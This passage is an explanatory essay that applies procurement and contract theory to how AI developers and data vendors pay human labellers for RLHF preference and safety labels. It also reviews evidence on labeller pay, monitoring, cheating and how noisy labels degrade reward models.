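# Paying Human Labellers of Preference and Safety Data: What Procurement and Contract Theory Predict About Label Quality

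## What is the buyer buying, and what must the theory predict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores guide the language model's next round of training. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the method standard. The people who judge the answers, called labellers, are paid for their work, often through data companies such as Scale AI and Appen.

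Part of training a language model is a procurement problem. The developer pays for judgement, cannot watch the labellers judging, and often has no right answer to check the result against. Economists study such purchases using procurement theory, which deals with buying from suppliers whose costs the buyer does not know, and contract theory, which deals with paying for work the buyer cannot see. Both have implications for label quality.

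### One purchase from start to finish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) examine a single comparison from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

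That choice is a preference label, a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The developer receives a record of the prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice. The developer can't tell from this record whether the labeller read both answers, knew anything about South African politics, or just clicked on the longer one.

Developers buy comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they like better, while few could write an ideal answer to every prompt. A single comparison is worth very little, but a great many become useful when the developer fits a reward model to them. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

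To get from choices to scores the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, 88% if it scores two points higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher. The log-odds of preferring an answer equal its lead in score, so adding ten to both scores changes none of these probabilities. The developer can therefore learn from preference labels how much better one answer is than the other, but not whether either is good.

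Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the developer's software computes a penalty, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Suppose the reward model puts one answer two points ahead. If the labeller agrees, the penalty is about 0.13. If the labeller picks the other answer, the penalty is about 2.13, and training moves the scores towards that choice. This happens whether the labeller was bored or disagreed after careful thought, because the software cannot distinguish the two cases.

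Then the language model itself goes back into training. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term is a charge for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that training started from, and $\tau$ sets how heavy the charge is. The charge is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it, training tends to find answers that score well by exploiting the estimate's mistakes. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. They still have to buy the same labels.

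By this stage, one labeller's work is mixed with everyone else's, and often with labels from other AI systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Humans Help LLMs* that it is nearly impossible to judge a labeller reliably from the finished model's performance. A buyer who wants to pay for good work therefore needs an earlier sign of it.

### Safety labels

Developers also buy safety labels, which are judgements of whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is safer. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Their team of a little over 28 labellers, working jointly with AI, marked 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for harm, using 19 categories (including drugs, privacy violation and cybercrime) and three levels of severity. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, they separately recorded which was more helpful and which was less harmful.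 Separating the two is sensible because a flat refusal to explain how to pick a lock may be safer but less helpful, and a single "better" label would leave the labeller to settle that trade-off alone.

The two forms of safety label differ in how easy they are to get right, or at least to agree on. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from a sibling project, labellers agreed on 81.68% of the harmful-or-harmless marks, but only 60.91% of the time on which answer was less harmful and 62.39% on which was more helpful. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Carelessness could explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it, since two careful people can differ about which of two mildly bad answers is worse.

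### Is there a right answer to buy?

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, opens with an example in which the audience had to say which of two chatbots had written the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish. They could not look up the answer, as they could if asked who is president of South Africa. Lambert thinks developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. If so, the hard-to-check cases are the main reason for buying preference labels.

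Liu, Wang and colleagues define a good label as whatever a labeller says after real consideration, and a bad one as a coin flip. Under this definition, careful labellers can disagree, and quality depends on effort, which money might plausibly buy.

It may be too generous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the wording. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many labellers, but these errors were systematic. Better pay can get a labeller to read both answers, which is the effort the economic theory covers, but it is much less clear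 that pay can supply a view the labeller does not have.

### Two things the buyer cannot see

Before hiring, the buyer does not know the lowest pay a labeller would accept or how well they judge answers. One labeller might compare two answers for 20 cents while another would want 50, and only some can spot a dangerous drug dose. Labellers know these things better than the buyer does and may have reasons not to reveal them. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

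After hiring, the buyer does not see how hard the labeller works, a problem called moral hazard. The person who can spot the dangerous dose may be tired, or may have noticed that clicking at random pays the same. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes adverse selection more generally as the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to carry out hidden actions as planned.

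A bad label looks the same in the data whether the labeller could not do better or did not try. The remedies differ, however. Screening and training help with ability but do little for effort. A bonus for good work may raise effort, but it cannot quickly give labellers knowledge they lack, such as pharmacology.

Pay can also affect both how hard people work and who takes the job, which makes its effects hard to separate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström's Nobel prize, cites an auto glass company that switched from fixed wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the rise came from the average worker doing more, and the other half from more productive people choosing to work there. Likewise, finding that well-paid labellers produce better labels than badly paid ones doesn't show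 whether the money made people careful or attracted careful people. Label quality is also harder to measure than the glass company's output, which could be counted.

None of this requires labellers to be dishonest. Liu, Wang and colleagues point to exhaustion and missing expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels. Some labellers might also misreport on purpose, to push a model towards their own views. That is a different problem from laziness, and paying for care would not obviously solve it.

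### What the buyer can see and what a contract can use

A buyer may know that work is bad and still be unable to pay less for it. Suppose a project manager reads a hundred of a labeller's choices and is sure the labeller was rushing. The manager has observed low quality, but "seemed to be rushing" is a poor contract term because the labeller can deny it and no outsider could settle the dispute. To make pay depend on quality, the parties have to describe good work in advance and measure it afterwards in a way that a court or another referee could confirm. Quality that meets this standard is verifiable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology. Nobody can say beforehand exactly what the invention should be, and perhaps nobody can prove afterwards how good it was.

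Labelling is somewhere in between. The number of labels and the time between clicks are verifiable, but neither is the same as quality. Agreement with an expert's label is verifiable once the buyer and labeller have settled on the expert. So is accuracy on gold questions, which are items with known answers that the buyer hides among the ordinary ones. All of these are proxies for care, and a careless labeller can pass them by luck while a careful one can still fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the care itself as "neither directly observed nor directly contracted upon".

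According to Lambert, buyer and vendor agree on the detailed labelling instructions after they have signed the contract. These instructions define a good label, so the parties sign before they have settled the standard of the work.

The buyer has two tools, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out for a company and a single labeller. The company can check some of the work, and it can tie pay to the results. Each tool is of little use without the other, because checks that never affect pay give the labeller little reason to change, and a bonus has to be based on some measure of the work.

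### Choosing the rule

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that treats the payment rule as something to be chosen. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) is the model for much of it. In the paper, a seller has one object and does not know what the bidders would pay. Myerson finds which of all possible auctions brings in the most money on average, given that bidders will stay away if taking part leaves them worse off, and will lie about what the object is worth to them if they gain by lying.

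A rule is incentive compatible if the behaviour the designer wants, such as telling the truth, is also each person's own best choice. Many reasonable-looking rules don't meet this condition. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a mediator sets the price between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, with even chances, and each knows only their own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller to whom the object is worth nothing does better by lying. Telling the truth brings a price of $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an average of $30. Claiming that the object is worth $80 loses the sale half the time and brings $90 the other half, for an average of $45.

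Myerson changes the rule to remove the incentive to lie. When exactly one side is eager to trade, the mediator now blocks the deal one time in six. If the deal goes through, the eager side gains $20 and the reluctant side gains $0. An eager seller then expects to gain $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth.

A seller who values the object at $0 now gets $20 from a reluctant buyer, instead of the $10 they would get by splitting the difference. A seller who claims $80 now gets $80 instead of $90. To keep claims honest, however, the mediator one time in twelve blocks a trade that both sides would have welcomed.

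A developer buying labels faces the auction problem in reverse, because only the suppliers know their own costs, and a low-cost supplier is tempted to claim high ones. To prevent this, the buyer has to leave low-cost suppliers some profit, and economists include that profit in a supplier's "virtual cost" when they work out whom to hire. Because effort is hidden, the payment must also make it worthwhile for labellers to work as carefully as the buyer intends. Myerson-style mechanism design therefore means choosing the payment rule that is best for the buyer, given that labellers will turn down a bad deal and, once hired, will do what suits them.

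Myerson's auction model fits labelling imperfectly because the object in his auction already exists and no bid can make it worse, whereas a label is produced only after someone accepts the price. Label buyers therefore face hidden effort as well as adverse selection. The theory of hidden effort developed largely apart from auction theory, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets adverse selection aside to explain it.

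Developers also have good reason to care which payment rule they pick. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observe it. A different payment rule can attract different people, change how carefully they work, and so produce a different reward model.

### Six predictions

Taken together, the two bodies of theory predict the following about pay and label quality.

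1. The price decides who supplies labels, not how carefully they work.
2. Where cheap suppliers are also worse judges, price competition lowers quality.
3. Pay tied to a signal of quality raises care, and pay tied only to speed lowers it.
4. The weaker the signal, the more labels the buyer must check or the larger the bonus must be.
5. Paying labellers by comparing their answers works only if careful answers are more closely related to one another than lazy ones are.
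6. The prospect of valuable future work raises care.

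## How are preference and safety labels paid for?

Vendors, the data companies that supply AI developers, usually hire labellers as independent contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 "labor middlemen" between professionals and AI companies.

### From developer to labeller

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A labeller picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. One instruction guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", a standard that would be hard to enforce in court if a labeller misjudged it.

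The contract between developer and vendor covers the data the vendor will deliver and sometimes who may produce it. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which relays an investigation by Inc. magazine, reports that a former manager on the vendor Scale AI's work for Google said clients required people with certain degrees. A degree is far easier to verify than a careful judgement, although somebody still has to check that the worker has one.

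A separate contract binds the labeller to the vendor. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for an investigation, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One, called Katya in the article, had to sign a contract with Mercor, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues.

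The chain can include more companies or platforms than this. Katya found Mercor through a job advert from another company, Crossing Hurdles. Scale hired people through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Google used an outsourcing company, GlobalLogic, to review its Gemini chatbot's answers.

Hidden effort is also a problem between developer and vendor, because the developer can't see how thoroughly the vendor checks the work. Other contractors do much of this checking, and the vendor can't see how hard they work either. A developer could offer the vendor more money for accurate labels, but this would give labellers no reason to take more care unless the vendor also changed how it pays them.

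### What each form of pay rewards

Under hourly pay, a labeller earns the same for ten comparisons an hour as for sixty. This removes the reason to rush, but it gives no reason to think hard either. Labellers also earn the same when they are idle, so buyers who pay by the hour tend to want a minimum speed as well.

Pay per task has the opposite problem. Suppose a buyer offers 20 cents a comparison and doesn't check the work. A labeller who spends two minutes on each comparison earns $6 an hour, while one who clicks at random every ten seconds earns $72.

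Some buyers combine per-task and hourly pay. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks whose policy required payment per task. They used a timing script to estimate workers' hourly earnings and paid bonuses to anyone earning less than $15 an hour. The bonuses depended on time, not answer quality. They protected slow workers, but anyone already earning more than $15 an hour could still increase their earnings by working faster.

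The same team relied on screening workers to get good labels. It admitted only people with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate, then gave them a trial round. Fifty-six people passed by spending a plausible amount of time on the instructions and agreeing reasonably well with the other workers and with one of the researchers, who had done 17 of the tasks.

Hourly pay can turn into pay per task if the vendor limits the time for each one. A retail expert told Dzieza that the limit on her tasks had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, for example, that would cut the pay for one finished task from $400 to $175, though the contract would still describe the work as hourly.

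Unpaid waiting can also lower workers' effective hourly pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker reported earning $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Someone with those earnings who also waited eight hours without pay would make under $12 an hour.

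When waiting is unpaid, people want to grab tasks as soon as they appear, whether or not the tasks suit them. In Katya's second project, managers announced new work on the chat service Slack, and she said everyone dropped what they were doing and went at it like piranhas until the progress bar hit zero. Anyone who paused to reread the instructions got fewer tasks.

A buyer can also pay by results, for instance with a prize for each prompt that gets an unsafe answer out of a model. The buyer can then run the prompt and read the answer. But labellers will want the failures that are easiest to find, and twenty rewordings of one trick will pay as well as twenty different tricks unless the rules exclude repeats. Mercor asks some of its workers for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail at ordinary professional work. One of these workers told Dzieza that coming up with them sounds easy but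 is really hard.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic bought their early labels

OpenAI bought the labels for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) from Scale. It sent Scale instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The researchers agreed with Scale's labellers 38% of the time on which text had the requested sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25% agreement. The researchers noted that such low agreement made quality control difficult for Scale.

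A year later, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI supervised the work much more closely. It hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. Labellers first went through paid training, where they sometimes learnt immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

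After that, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers. The researchers ran a chat room and office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements over video. They kept good labellers for the whole project and fired the worst, but quality never affected anyone's hourly wage.

Here too, carelessness was not the only source of disagreement. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. On the hardest comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the least proficient labellers agreed with them. When the researchers talked a comparison over, their agreement rose to about 95%, so more thought could settle much of the disagreement.

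Taking the majority view of three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought one label per comparison because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

OpenAI also paid labellers by the hour for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web. The researchers thought the work was challenging and hard to split into simpler pieces, and hired mostly graduates. Ten people from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI supplied the data, but five of them produced about half of it, so its quality depended heavily on how careful those five were. Labellers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

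For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale and gave them a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group whose labels OpenAI did not use for training. Most of the 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey thought the pay was fair, though they may have been reluctant to criticise the company that hired them.

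Anthropic used Upwork and Mechanical Turk for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the task, and its researchers observed that this "incentivized quicker conversations". They also paid bonuses to make up for technical faults.

An example from the same paper suggests why speed matters. Someone asks where the word "gaol" comes from, and the model confidently gives a history with subtle mistakes. The researchers thought most readers would struggle to notice the mistakes without looking them up. Looking them up takes time, so a labeller paid a fixed sum per task earns less per hour by doing it.

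These papers don't show that hourly pay produces better labels. The tasks, people and amount of supervision all differed between projects, and nobody varied the pay while holding the rest fixed. Because of Mechanical Turk's rules, the choice of where to hire could also determine the form of pay before anyone had considered incentives.

### Rates at the end of 2026

Safety labels used to be among the cheapest data a developer could buy. Allwork.Space (2023), summarising a TIME investigation, reported that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of toxic content to workers in Kenya for about $2 an hour. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that the vendor, Sama, was winding down and selling its assets.

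Advertised rates are now far higher, at least for people in the United States. *The AI Training Rate Card* uses vendors' public listings, which the job board AITraining.jobs checks every hour. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The median for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and AI safety work was $90 an hour for roles open to US residents. The increase since the Kenyan contract is smaller than it looks, because attacking a model is different work from marking toxic passages, and the workers live in different countries.

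What a labeller can expect to earn depends greatly on the vendor, even for similar work:

| Kind of work | Lowest vendor median, per hour | Highest vendor median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and AI safety (open to US residents) | $50, Mercor | $150, AfterQuery |
| Law, medicine and finance (open to US residents) | $24, Volga Partners | $300, Surge AI |
| Medicine and nursing | $37, Invisible | $180, Handshake AI |
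| Law | $20, RWS TrainAI Community | $141, IXO |
| Software and IT | $30, Rise Data Labs | $110, IXO |

Some of the gap must come from differences in the jobs, since "law" could mean a paralegal or a partner, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If buyers could easily see quality, a vendor charging for $150-an-hour safety work would have to show that it was better than $50-an-hour safety work.

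The highest figures come from individual adverts. In October, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Poets can get $150 an hour from Mercor, and its chief executive explains why in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler.

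Job adverts give an hourly rate but not the number of hours on offer. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That averages about $133 each, less than an hour's pay at the poets' rate. Many of them presumably work only occasionally. The $15 median in the union's survey covers a different and probably worse-paid group, but it is based on what people said they had earned.

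### Why developers moved to experts

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had increasingly turned to newer vendors such as Mercor, which specialise in finding experts. Scale had also been moving from simple labelling towards work done by better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees.

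Dzieza traces the change to a weakness in preference labels. Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test existed for a financial analysis or an advert, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for such work.

The result is a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam for lawyers. In contract theory, a rubric is an attempt to make quality verifiable. It replaces "Is this a good analysis?" with narrower questions that two people, or a person and a model, are more likely to answer alike.

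Somebody still has to judge whether the rubric is good. Vendors pay some workers to write rubrics, others to grade the rubrics, and others to judge chatbots' answers against them. A careless rubric could do more damage than a careless preference label, since the developer may apply it to thousands of answers.

Hiring has changed along with the work. Mercor screens recruits through video interviews run by AI. The AI asked one recruit, Katya, specific questions about her CV. An interview like this addresses adverse selection because it may show whether someone knows how to write advertising copy, but it shows very little about how hard they will work once hired.

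### Clocks, cancellations and removals

Mercor's workers told Dzieza that a program called Insightful recorded their time to the second and monitored everything they did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. If a worker typed nothing for a few minutes, a message popped up to check whether they had been working. Data companies defend such software as necessary for accurate timekeeping and for catching people who use AI.

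Typing is a poor measure of care. A labeller comparing two long answers should mostly be reading, and a thoughtful reader types about as little as someone who has left their desk.

Tracking workers' time can also produce false records. Chris, a television writer, said he switched the program off while reading instructions so that he would appear faster, and worked unpaid when he ran over the limit. He had noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that they had run over tended to be gone the next day. If managers use recorded times to set later limits, unrecorded work like Chris's will make workers who record all their time look slow. In the union's survey, more than half the workers whose tasks came with estimated times felt these were often too short for accurate work.

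Projects can end without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. A later project gave her the same amount of time for almost the same work, but she also had to stump the model, and it paid $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described this pattern of rising demands and falling pay. People with grievances may be more willing to talk to a journalist, but the details of the workers' accounts match closely.

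Another vendor, GlobalLogic, also dismissed more than 200 people working on Google's AI without notice in 2025, according to Deccan Herald, citing Wired. Labellers have less to gain from doing the work well if they may soon lose it regardless of how well they do it.

### Random clicks, chatbots and spam

Some cheating is well documented. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had been removed for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The number of people it fails to catch is unknown.

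Reviewers look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. One document bars them from using AI detectors, on the grounds that these are unreliable, and from telling labellers what raised suspicion. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but also harder for honest workers who are wrongly flagged to appeal. Scale's records suggest that mistakes happen. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, citing Business Insider, describes spreadsheets in which the company marked some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

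Time pressure seems to be one cause. When the retail expert's time limit reached three and a half hours, she switched off the monitoring program and asked two chatbots how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human, although her employer was paying for human expertise.

The most serious allegations concern Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore reports that internal documents obtained by Inc. described large amounts of "spam" in a programme meant for experts, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said many spammers were paid anyway, and some who were caught returned by disguising their location with software. A former manager said nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients asked for, and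 that Scale once put 800 spammers into a single team.

Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents support the claim that spam was coming in, but they don't show how much of it reached Google, which is what would matter for a model.

Preference labels are even easier to fake than written work, because a random click leaves no clues such as odd punctuation. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. This is a single self-report, and it would be very hard to confirm from the labels.

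## How do bad labels change a reward model?

Other people's labels can outweigh bad ones, depending on the kind of error. For example, they can outweigh the labels of a contractor who clicked at random or picked the worst answer.

Labellers who stop reading and click on either answer make random errors, which don't consistently favour one kind of answer. If they instead save time by always picking the longer answer, their errors are biased and push the reward model towards longer answers. A strategic labeller may read both answers closely and then misreport their preference to try to steer the finished model.

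### Random errors and the care level

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a labeller by a single number, the care level $\eta$, which is the share of items the labeller judges carefully. On the rest the labeller flips a coin. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful labeller prefers the first of two answers. The first answer then wins in two ways: the labeller is careful and prefers it, with probability $\eta p$, or is careless and happens to click on it, with probability $(1-\eta)/2$. The recorded probability is the sum:

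$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand side shows that carelessness pulls the recorded probability towards 50% but never past it.

Suppose 80% of careful labellers would prefer the first answer and the care level is 0.7. The recorded probability that the first answer is preferred is then 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds, so the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90, but the first answer still scores higher.

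More data can repair this kind of damage. With only a few labels, the coin flips may favour the worse answer, but over many labels they cancel out and the recorded share settles near 71%. A majority vote of three labellers with a care level of 0.7 picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, as often as one fully careful labeller. A buyer who knows the care level can also recover the original share of 0.8 by calculating (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7.

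Usually the buyer doesn't know it. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) apply the same formula to ordinary chatbot users who choose between two answers, and give an example of the difficulty. A fully careful person who prefers one model's answers 60% of the time chooses that model as often as someone who would always prefer it but pays attention to only a fifth of the items and chooses at random on the rest.

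The formula also assumes that labellers take equal care on every item. They probably guess more often on long or difficult ones, so their errors will be concentrated where careful judgement is hardest to get.

### Biased errors

Suppose labellers rush 30% of items and always choose the longer answer when they rush. If 60% of careful labellers prefer the shorter answer in a pair, it will receive only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the recorded choices. The reward model will then score the longer answer higher, and more labels of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

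If the same labellers had clicked at random when rushing, the shorter answer would still have led, with 57% of the labels. Under the length bias, a shorter answer leads only if more than 71% of careful labellers prefer it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models have favoured longer answers since the first uses of RLHF on language models, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the data. But longer answers are sometimes better, so a buyer can't simply remove the effect of length afterwards. According to the same paper, two methods of doing so made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

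*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases in reward models to skews in their training data. Agreement with the user is another source of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that the direction in which the model shifts depends on whether labellers tend to favour answers that endorse the user's stance. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because people like being agreed with. If so, a buyer could reduce the bias at little cost by giving the two jobs to different people.

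### Experiments with deliberately bad labels

Researchers measure the damage by reversing some of the labels in a dataset and training on the result. A reversed label does more harm than a random one, because half of random labels are correct by chance. Reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is equivalent to a care level of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so reversing 15% gives a care level of 0.7. By the same arithmetic, the contractor did twice as much damage when picking the worst answer as when choosing at random.

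*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. A larger model supplied the "right" preferences, and the researchers made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

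When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little with 45% of labels wrong, which corresponds to a care level of 0.1. With 50% wrong, training made the model worse.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theoretical reason for this tolerance. They prove that, if good and bad answers are easy enough to tell apart, the model's error rate can stay near zero despite a share of wrong labels that approaches 50% as the dataset grows. When the answers are harder to tell apart, the amount of data needed rises steeply.

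Newer experiments on reward models are less comforting. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed in the smaller model's training data, and when 33% were reversed in the larger model's.

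However, reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The care-level formula predicts this, since random errors shrink the gaps between scores before they change the order. A developer who checks only accuracy may therefore not notice that the labels have got worse.

The reward models' scores also depended more on answer length as the labels got worse. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors can therefore make a reward model more biased towards long answers, even though the errors themselves favour neither long nor short ones.

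Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers that were no better than random ones. But the scores it gave its picks rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

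The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the reward models still worked fairly well, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the signal. Gao and colleagues, in contrast, found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. The findings probably differ because Wu reversed all the close pairs, which amounts to a bias, whereas a labeller who guesses on them gets about half right.

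Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, come closest to testing the care level directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people also say how much better the preferred answer is. They replaced some of the labels with completely random ones, as a careless labeller would. RewardBench, a public test, then measured how often the reward model ranked the better answer higher:

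| Random labels | Care level | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 84% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 76% | 88% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 72% | 74% |
| 100% | 0 | 53% | 48% |

The first column counts only the labels the researchers added. The original labels contained errors too, so the true care levels were lower than listed. The scores also vary by chance. For instance, accuracy on reasoning rose from 62% to 72% when the share of random labels went from half to three-quarters, which can't be a benefit of worse data.

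Even so, the reward model performed surprisingly well with labellers who were careful only half the time. It also performed well when the researchers randomly moved every label up or down one step on the scale, which left average accuracy at 85%. Getting the strength of a preference slightly wrong seems to matter much less than not reading the answers.

### Training that allows for errors

If a developer knows what share of labels is wrong, it can correct for them in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard correction. If $L$ is the usual penalty for a label and $L'$ is the penalty if that label were reversed, the developer uses

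$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\, L'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

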